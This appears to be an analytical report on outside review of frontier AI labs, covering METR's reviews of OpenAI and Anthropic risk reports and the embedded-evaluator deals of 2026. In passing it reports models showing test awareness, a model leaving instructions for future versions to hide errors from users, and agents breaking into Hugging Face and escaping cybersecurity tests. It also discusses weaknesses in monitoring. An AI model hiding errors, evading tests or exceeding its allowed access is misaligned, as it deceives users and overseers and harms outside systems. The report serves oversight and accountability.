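| Drawing out the model's abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests and benchmarks | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | none made | 0 of 1 |
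| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

The difference probably comes from one urgent item, a request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI listed it as adopted and wrote that it had "clarified the preparedness criteria." METR considered it only partly addressed and did not count it as implemented. Counting it would bring METR's total to nine. This can't be confirmed from the model card, which gives no separate figure for METR.

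The card gives combined figures for all three reviewers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It adopted nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent and two of the other 10.

These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the 22 leaves five for the other two reviewers, but subtracting its six urgent recommendations from the 12 leaves six urgent ones. Perhaps OpenAI merged overlapping recommendations, and another reviewer had marked one as urgent when METR had not.

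A bigger gap is that OpenAI turned down 11 recommendations and published reasons for only the three urgent ones. The appendix does not list the other eight. METR reports that OpenAI told it which of its recommendations the company had adopted and why it had not adopted the rest. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had "provided rationales for those we did not adopt," which was true of what it told METR but not of what it published.

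### Two recommendations OpenAI adopted

One of METR's urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model reads a laboratory procedure containing an error and must work out how to fix it. METR singled it out because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. If the altered gpt-oss did badly on ProtocolQA only because OpenAI hadn't trained it on similar problems, an attacker could do better than the results suggested.

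METR therefore asked for training data closer to the test. OpenAI had o3 insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, but the resulting model still fell short of the experts. The paper describes the data and reports the score but does not include the data itself. Taking this advice is better evidence of OpenAI's care than clarifying a paragraph, because it made a higher score more likely, which could have complicated the release.

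METR also asked for plots showing how scores change when a model gets more computing power or more attempts. If scores keep rising, a patient attacker could exceed the main reported score. OpenAI replied that it had added plots for both biology and hacking.

Wallace and colleagues plotted the effect of taking the most common of many answers on only one of their biology tests, where it made no difference. They also included plots for hacking, and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set of hacking challenges. METR's account credits OpenAI with plots for only one test, fewer than the paper contains, but still counts the recommendation as implemented.

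### Three it rejected

One reviewer asked OpenAI to use "best-of-N" scaffolding in all its tests, meaning software around the model that has it produce several candidate answers and select the best. OpenAI replied that it had already done some of this work elsewhere and expected to learn little more from repeating every test.

Readers can check OpenAI's reason against the paper, which supports it better for hacking than for biology. For hacking, none of the extra methods the team tried added more than four percentage points. For biology, the team reported only the test of taking the most common answer, which is a different technique. In the limitations section, the team also cited earlier studies in which more elaborate scaffolds improved performance, and listed a form of best-of-N among the methods that might raise scores.

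Reviewers also recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds for High because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, explaining that it provided a safety signal no other test did and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. The card describes each test, so readers can judge whether ProtocolQA measures something distinct.

It is harder to tell whether keeping ProtocolQA made OpenAI more or less cautious. Every model in the comparison scored below the experts on it. If a model has to beat experts on every test to be rated High, keeping ProtocolQA made that rating harder to reach and the release easier to justify. If beating them on any one test were enough, keeping it could only have made OpenAI more cautious. OpenAI can't have been using the second rule, because o3 had beaten experts on three tests and still wasn't rated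 High. ProtocolQA may therefore have helped keep both o3 and gpt-oss from being rated High. It mattered less once OpenAI added a new troubleshooting test, because every model fell short of the expert threshold on that test too.

The last of the three concerned what an open model adds for an attacker who can already use closed ones. The card summarizes it only briefly, but the reviewer seems to have wanted OpenAI to score closed models with refusals counted as zero, then see how far an open model could make up for those refusals. OpenAI answered that closed models had refused almost none of these questions in its past testing, because most are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. The exception was a set of questions directly about creating biological threats.

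Outsiders could check part of this by asking a closed model the publicly available questions and counting the refusals. OpenAI's reason is probably sound, but if closed models answer nearly all of the questions, the tests can't measure how much an attacker gains from a model that never refuses.

### The missing criteria for High

METR had asked OpenAI to give clear criteria for rating a model High, and to justify both those criteria and the inclusion of ProtocolQA. OpenAI explained what ProtocolQA adds, but for the criteria it pointed to "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". In the paper, this phrase describes how OpenAI judges the risk of the whole release, which depends on more than the model's capability.

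In the card, OpenAI calls the 80th-percentile expert score on the new troubleshooting test, 36.4 per cent, an "indicative threshold." But it doesn't explain how many such thresholds a model must pass, or which expert baseline counts when there are several. On one multiple-choice biology test, whether the models performed at expert level depends on the baseline. All the models tested scored above the 80th-percentile expert's 63 per cent but below the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent.

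When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that there were "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

OpenAI has a fair argument for leaving some room for judgement, because tests can be faulty. An earlier version of ProtocolQA overstated what models could do until OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. A mechanical rule based on the old scores could have given the wrong answer. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't show the thresholds to METR, which had signed a non-disclosure agreement and already seen other unpublished material.

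Private thresholds may still do some good inside the company if someone there can stop colleagues from moving them after the results come in. They do very little for outsiders, because a company that had moved its thresholds, or had never set any, could just as easily make the same statement. METR would prefer developers to publish fixed thresholds and not revise them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggested that developers could update them regularly if they showed them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests.

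### Publication and its effect

OpenAI published its answers in the model card on release day, when anyone could already download the weights. METR published its account 79 days later, on 23 October, after OpenAI had reviewed and approved the text.

METR wrote that this review did not change its conclusions, but that it had made one material edit. When discussing how OpenAI followed up on the request for criteria, METR's draft had mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI treats the content of pre-release drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove this. METR removed it and disclosed the deletion in a footnote.

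OpenAI may have been applying its usual rule, but the deletion affected the one urgent recommendation that METR did not count as implemented. OpenAI claimed to have clarified its criteria, and comparing the two versions would have helped readers judge that claim.

The written answers made OpenAI easier to hold to account. Because OpenAI had listed the criteria as clarified, METR could explain publicly why it disagreed, and readers could compare the three published rejections with the paper. But the answers gave no one any power over the release. METR could not delay the release of the weights until OpenAI produced its thresholds, and by the time METR published its objection, OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model. OpenAI could also have left all 22 recommendations unanswered and released gpt-oss on the same day.

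## METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic gives METR more to examine than OpenAI did with gpt-oss, when METR reviewed OpenAI's method of testing. In its risk reports, Anthropic sets out its full case that the risks from its models are acceptable, and it lets METR criticise that case in public. A risk report covers the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence that this is unlikely, and the safeguards in place. METR published five reviews of such reports, or of sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026.

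### What Anthropic's policy promises

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first risk report, written as practice for duties that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later include. That policy sets out which dangers Anthropic watches for as its models improve and what it plans to do about them. Version 3 of the policy took effect in February 2026. It dropped an earlier promise to pause development and made risk reports regular, and Anthropic now plans to publish one every three to six months.

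Anthropic's promise of outside review is vaguer. The company will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but it sets no date. Mowshowitz lists senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, as possible vetoes on major advances in capability, but an outside reviewer has no such veto. The trust may ask for an outside review but had not done so by the August 2026 report, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

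Anthropic has invited METR to review its risk reports, and METR has published its reviews. METR takes no payment, though Anthropic and other companies give it access and free use of their models. Mowshowitz's account of the policy includes no duty for Anthropic to answer reviewers or follow their advice, and he remarks that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment." So Anthropic keeps full discretion over its releases, whatever METR concludes.

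### The pilot review and its redactions

The pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. One example is poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October, the same day as the report. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft, a critique by one of Anthropic's teams, sample data from earlier tests, and written responses to a list of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. To check the accuracy of those responses, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published.

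METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concluded that "catastrophic sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is low." METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could be reasoning towards bad ends without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's tests. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were so limited, and the possibility only slightly reduced its confidence.

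METR's questions also led Anthropic to find a mistake and revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Over successive drafts, METR's count of significant issues fell from six to three and its count of minor ones from 17 to nine, although some of the remaining issues were new.

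Anthropic removed some passages before publication. Readers of a redacted document usually can't tell whether a gap hides a trade secret or an embarrassing fact. To help with this, Anthropic gave METR both versions and asked it to comment publicly on four things:

- the kind of material removed, and how much of it there was
- whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons
- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
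- whether any of the hidden text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR could comment freely on the redactions as long as it revealed nothing confidential. It reported that they were fairly small, that Anthropic had marked each one, and that they covered training methods, data filtering, differences between models and internal research. Only the material comparing Opus 4 with its predecessor and with Opus 4.1 affected METR's assessment. METR agreed that the details should stay private, but at METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public version that it had shared them with METR.

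Readers of the pilot report therefore know where text was redacted, roughly what it says, and that an outsider who read it still accepted the conclusion. This is much better than an unexplained redaction, but readers have to trust METR, which in turn had to trust Anthropic on some points. For instance, METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4.

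A non-disclosure agreement also gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes.

### Two reviews of the case for Opus 4.6

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic issued a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it released Opus 4.5, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. METR again received an unredacted copy and other materials. In its review of 12 March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

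METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how much Anthropic's alignment tests could detect. METR thought test awareness might have weakened the results, and it had noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It had published much the same worry about Opus 4 less than five months earlier, but the problem remained. That doesn't mean Anthropic ignored the worry, since Apollo ran into the same difficulty with OpenAI's models and nobody seems to have a good solution.

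Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR expected the public version to change accordingly. METR published separate reviews of the old and new versions and recommended that readers use its review of the old one. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer could otherwise avoid public criticism by correcting the text before the review came out.

The harshest review, that of 8 May, covered only the section of the February 2026 risk report on the danger that AI might automate research and development. Anthropic argued there that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026), which had also seen non-public material, wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

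Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. More fundamentally, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. Anthropic prepared a revised version, but METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reached the same judgement on the evidence.

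METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion. By then it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and there were no public reports of the model automating any key field. METR wrote that it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. In March it had also written that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

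Both agreements therefore rested partly on evidence from after the release, which a reviewer working before the launch would not have had. METR could have run its own tests earlier, so it might still have agreed in May. But a launch-day review based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report would probably have reached an adverse finding.

### The August report and a factor of 1.97

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. The report raised Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published its review of the section on this risk on 20 October, according to its list of publications. Mowshowitz's heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* appears to refer to this review.

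On 5 November, METR published its review of the section on automated research. The central question was whether Anthropic had reached a threshold in its policy. One way to reach it is for the pace of AI progress to double, with AI's contribution to research plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2."

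METR had also read the private version, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). So Anthropic's public statement was true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

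This is probably the best example of why it helps to have a reviewer who can read the redacted material. METR gave readers the number they most needed without publishing Anthropic's underlying data.

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the last date the report covered, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In a separate study published the same day, METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If the figures in the August report are similarly uncertain, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

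For the separate study, METR investigated the question itself instead of criticising Anthropic's argument. It had about 11 weeks, a large amount of internal data and around 15 interviews with staff. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the result, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR's findings did depend on it. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative."

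The cuts in the 2025 pilot review were small, and readers could follow most of the argument for themselves. Readers of the 2026 study could learn from METR's comments on the redactions how much was missing, but they could not weigh the evidence and had to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions in the study matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a further report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy. His post did not address METR's complaint that the August report had understated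 the acceleration.

### Reviewing last season's models

Every review came out after people had begun using the models it covered.

| METR's review | Subject | Time since Anthropic's report | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot report, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Same day | Opus 4, on sale for 159 days |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage report, Opus 4.6 | 29 days | Opus 4.6, on sale for weeks |
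| 8 May 2026 | February report, automated research | Over two months | Opus 4.6 |
| 20 October 2026 | August report, misalignment | 67 days | Opus 5.5, released after the August report |
| 5 November 2026 | August report, automated research | 83 days | Opus 5.5 and newer models inside Anthropic |

The delay matters most when a stronger model arrives in the meantime. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and offered them only to selected partners until June. METR's agreement in May covered Opus 4.6 and anything less capable, so it did not extend to the strongest models Anthropic already had.

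The same thing happened in the autumn. By the time METR published in November, Anthropic had trained three more models that it had not released. It finished training them in July, in August–September and in September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. At least the last two came after the period the August report covered. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These informal self-reports probably shouldn't be taken at face value. Even so, Anthropic had not written about the models most relevant to automated research.

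A delay matters more when progress is faster. METR's review of the August report's section on automated research came 113 days after the end of the period the report covered. If Anthropic was advancing at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

### What changed after the reviews

If published disagreement constrains a developer, it should have changed some conclusion, safeguard or release date. METR's reviews most clearly affected the reports themselves. Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure in the pilot, and revised the February texts while METR was reviewing them. In May, METR also asked for better leading indicators and for attention to acceleration short of full automation, and Anthropic discussed both in August. Anthropic appears to have taken this advice, though its research was speeding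 up, so it had its own reasons to measure the acceleration.

The best candidate for a changed conclusion is the one about the threshold for automated research. When Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its study and review three days later. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the study and was giving her own opinion. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

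METR's work may well have had some influence on the decision, but the dates are also consistent with other explanations. Anthropic had to see METR's draft in order to redact it, so it probably knew the findings before they were public. But Anthropic explained the decision by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not by any review. A company about to sell shares also has a strong legal reason not to understate its risks.

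The decision also did not stop a release. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November, one day before the filing. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner describes the safeguards planned under the policy for a company past the threshold, including closer recording of AI development and more systematic alignment tests. These safeguards follow from Anthropic's own determination and policy.

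There is less evidence on other safeguards. In 2025 METR advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning, and found it promising that the company had suggested steps in that direction. But one of Mowshowitz's headings on the August 2026 report is "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". Anthropic held Mythos-class models back from general release for months, but Amodei attributes the delay to the need for stronger cyber safeguards.

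There is no documented case of a METR review changing a release date, a safeguard on a model in use, or Anthropic's overall rating of a risk.

This doesn't show that Anthropic would ignore METR. In the first four reviews METR accepted that the risk was low, and in the fifth most of its researchers leaned towards Anthropic's view of the threshold, so even a developer that always followed METR's advice would have had no reason to delay a launch. The public has not yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a risk was unacceptable.

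### Agreement from a reviewer who can object

METR's reviews may be more useful for informing the public than for changing Anthropic's behaviour. A reviewer's endorsement is evidence that a report is right only if the reviewer is more likely to object to wrong reports than to right ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all risk reports reach the right conclusion. If a reviewer would endorse 95 per cent of reports whether they were right or wrong, an endorsed report would still have a 50 per cent chance of being right. If the reviewer would endorse 95 per cent of the right reports but only 30 per cent of the wrong ones, that chance would rise to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76 per cent.

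METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May it wrote that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, and in November it wrote that the public report understated what was going on. Anthropic kept working with METR after the May review and gave it what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data" for a separate study. A company that only wanted endorsements would probably have looked for a gentler reviewer. Inviting METR back is therefore somewhat better evidence of care than inviting it the first time, when Anthropic could still hope for an easy review.

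METR's endorsements add most when it has checked private information, rather than relied on public evidence such as Opus 4.6 having been on sale for weeks without a disaster. But those private checks often depend on Anthropic's honesty. The mistake about training pressure came to light because METR asked a good follow-up question and Anthropic looked into it properly. A developer that wanted to mislead its reviewer could have repeated its first answer.

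METR has acknowledged such limits elsewhere. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot study of several developers, who had no right to approve what METR published. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but warned that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability."

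## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly started from arguments Anthropic had already written. An embedded evaluator can start by examining the training records and monitoring logs and talking to the people who made the decisions, sometimes while the model is still in training. In September 2026, several AI companies backed the idea of admitting such evaluators. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced which evaluators they would admit and on what terms.

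### The promises of September

Anthropic and OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each had one researcher working inside OpenAI. The researchers found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

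The public learned little from the OpenAI pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency next time.

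Anthropic and OpenAI made bigger promises after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models got out of cybersecurity tests and into other organisations' systems. On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed in an essay that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

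On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and what reaches the public.

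### What an evaluator can see from inside

Earlier tests mostly examined a finished or nearly finished model shortly before launch. Apollo Research argues that this will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, and wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments" as a standard part of AI safety. The evaluator would study how the model developed, using material such as copies saved during training, the developer's tasks and rewards, and records of how staff responded to warning signs.

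Access to training records could help with a problem Apollo had in testing GPT-6 Astra, which often showed awareness that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well in it, but it can't change its training records. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that told future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator with the training records could look for such instructions and check whether training had rewarded such behaviour.

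Outsiders may also need these records to interpret a good score. John Steidley works at Palisade Research, a group that studies whether models resist being shut down. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, he argued that if a model does well on a shutdown test, for example, only the training data can show whether the developer trained it for that test.

Working inside also lets evaluators study dangers that arise before a launch, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

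A fault is usually easier to fix when it is found early, because the developer has not yet announced a launch date or promised the model to customers. Finding faults early is good for safety, but an early fix is weaker evidence that the developer is careful, since even a careless company might retrain a model when it has months left to do so.

### Five conditions for credible evaluation

Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists in the field. They welcomed the companies' interest, citing posts by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. They asked all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators and set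 five minimum conditions:

- Independence: the company doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and pays it nothing that depends on what it finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- Varied expertise: the company embeds several organisations with different specialities, and encourages them to say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
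- Transparency: evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company can redact only for a limited time and to protect certain interests, such as security or customers' privacy.
- Protection from retaliation: evaluators are shielded from retaliatory lawsuits, and have funding they can rely on even if their findings are unflattering.
- Employee-level access: evaluators get what senior staff doing similar risk assessments get, including private conversations with relevant employees.

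All five conditions concern whether an evaluation is honest and well informed, and none requires a company to act on the result. The closest is the part of the transparency condition that says evaluators should have "prompt and unfiltered communication with the companies’ boards". That would stop executives from keeping a bad finding from the directors, but the directors could still ignore it.

The signatories may have left this out deliberately. They call their list incomplete and describe embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight. More than 100 people would also have found it harder to agree on when a finding should stop a release than on the need for private interviews.

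Apollo addressed the gap more directly in its own principles, published on 30 September, warning that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published between the letter and Apollo's principles, asked how to ensure that the results of the new access would be useful. Even with excellent access, an evaluator may learn too little to reach a conclusion, or may reach a sound one that the people deciding on the release never have to consider.

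### What Anthropic gave METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The Forum's letter exempts customer data but not architecture, so even this arrangement falls slightly short of the letter's fifth condition.

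METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. These rights are useful, but readers may still have to accept much of an assessment without seeing the evidence for it. In November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its study of research acceleration.

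Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Amodei's public promise may have helped METR, since a breakdown in the talks would have embarrassed Anthropic.

The fear of leaks is reasonable. An evaluator who works at several companies could carry a secret from one to another, and METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a leak would hurt a careful company about as much as a careless one, so accepting that risk doesn't help observers tell which companies are careful. Giving up the veto on publication is more informative, because doing so is riskier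 for a company with more to hide.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier.

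Anthropic says an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restriction, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio's arrangement doesn't yet include that freedom to publish, though Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, the consulting firm, as its first named embedded evaluator fits the condition of independence less well. Anthropic will pay for the work, which Accenture's AI business Faculty will lead. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Under the Forum's first condition, an evaluator should have no such business with the company it examines. Accenture may still do good work, but it could lose a valuable partner by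 publishing harsh findings. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it would risk much less by criticizing the company.

Anthropic compared its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

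The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports Krell's worry. OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and three outside researchers had six days on site in total. To read everything, each researcher would have had to read nearly 3,900 items a day. They instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

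A more basic difference from banking is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does. METR can publish a criticism, but in CNA's account of the arrangement, Anthropic has no duty to act on it.

Google and Meta gave outsiders some inside information before the September pledges. For METR's risk report covering February and March 2026, they let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. METR designed the exercise to repeat at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model. Google, Meta and xAI have signed the White House Accord, so they too have agreed to independent assessment of their safety controls.

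### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. The assessments focus on models during training and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work planned for all four.

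| Assessor | What it will examine | Access described so far |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with relevant code, training data, saved copies of models and authorised staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and separately the quality of its monitoring | Saved copies of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run |
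| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Models' internal computations during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, is the stage at which a model could learn to cheat or hide its mistakes. OpenAI chose its largest such run for METR, which avoided the suspicion that it had picked an easy one. METR would set its own priorities within that run. The second METR assessment is less certain because the two sides have agreed to it only in preliminary form.

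Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI, which describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for the findings and says they will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Turning down that much money suggests some independence, but an assessor whose main job is to help a developer is in a poor position to testify about that developer to the public.

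More is public about Apollo's terms than about the others', partly because OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain them. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert human control.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports, including its methods and the questions it couldn't assess.

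OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. This arrangement should work fairly well, because Apollo will have read the text that OpenAI wants to remove and can object if the reason seems false.

OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It has again agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but this promise is much harder to check. Apollo can't judge whether OpenAI had a good reason to withhold a document Apollo has never seen, and it may not know the document exists.

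Under a special rule for conversations with staff, Apollo can't publish information based on them unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI understandably wanted this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story.

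Of these terms, the attestation rule comes closest to requiring a response. OpenAI must either confirm a fact or decline to confirm it, and if it declines, Apollo may disclose that. But the rule doesn't require OpenAI to act on what it confirms. If an employee said that a manager had ignored a warning, OpenAI could confirm this and still do nothing about it. If OpenAI declined, readers might learn only that it had declined to confirm something.

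Boise State Public Radio, ITPro and Mother Jones all describe what the assessors may examine and publish. None mentions a requirement that OpenAI act on the assessors' findings, respond to them in writing or hold back a model because of them. The line about Goodfire comes closest, but it states what OpenAI's researchers intend to do. On this evidence, OpenAI keeps full discretion over whether and how to act on findings, as it did when outsiders tested its finished models.

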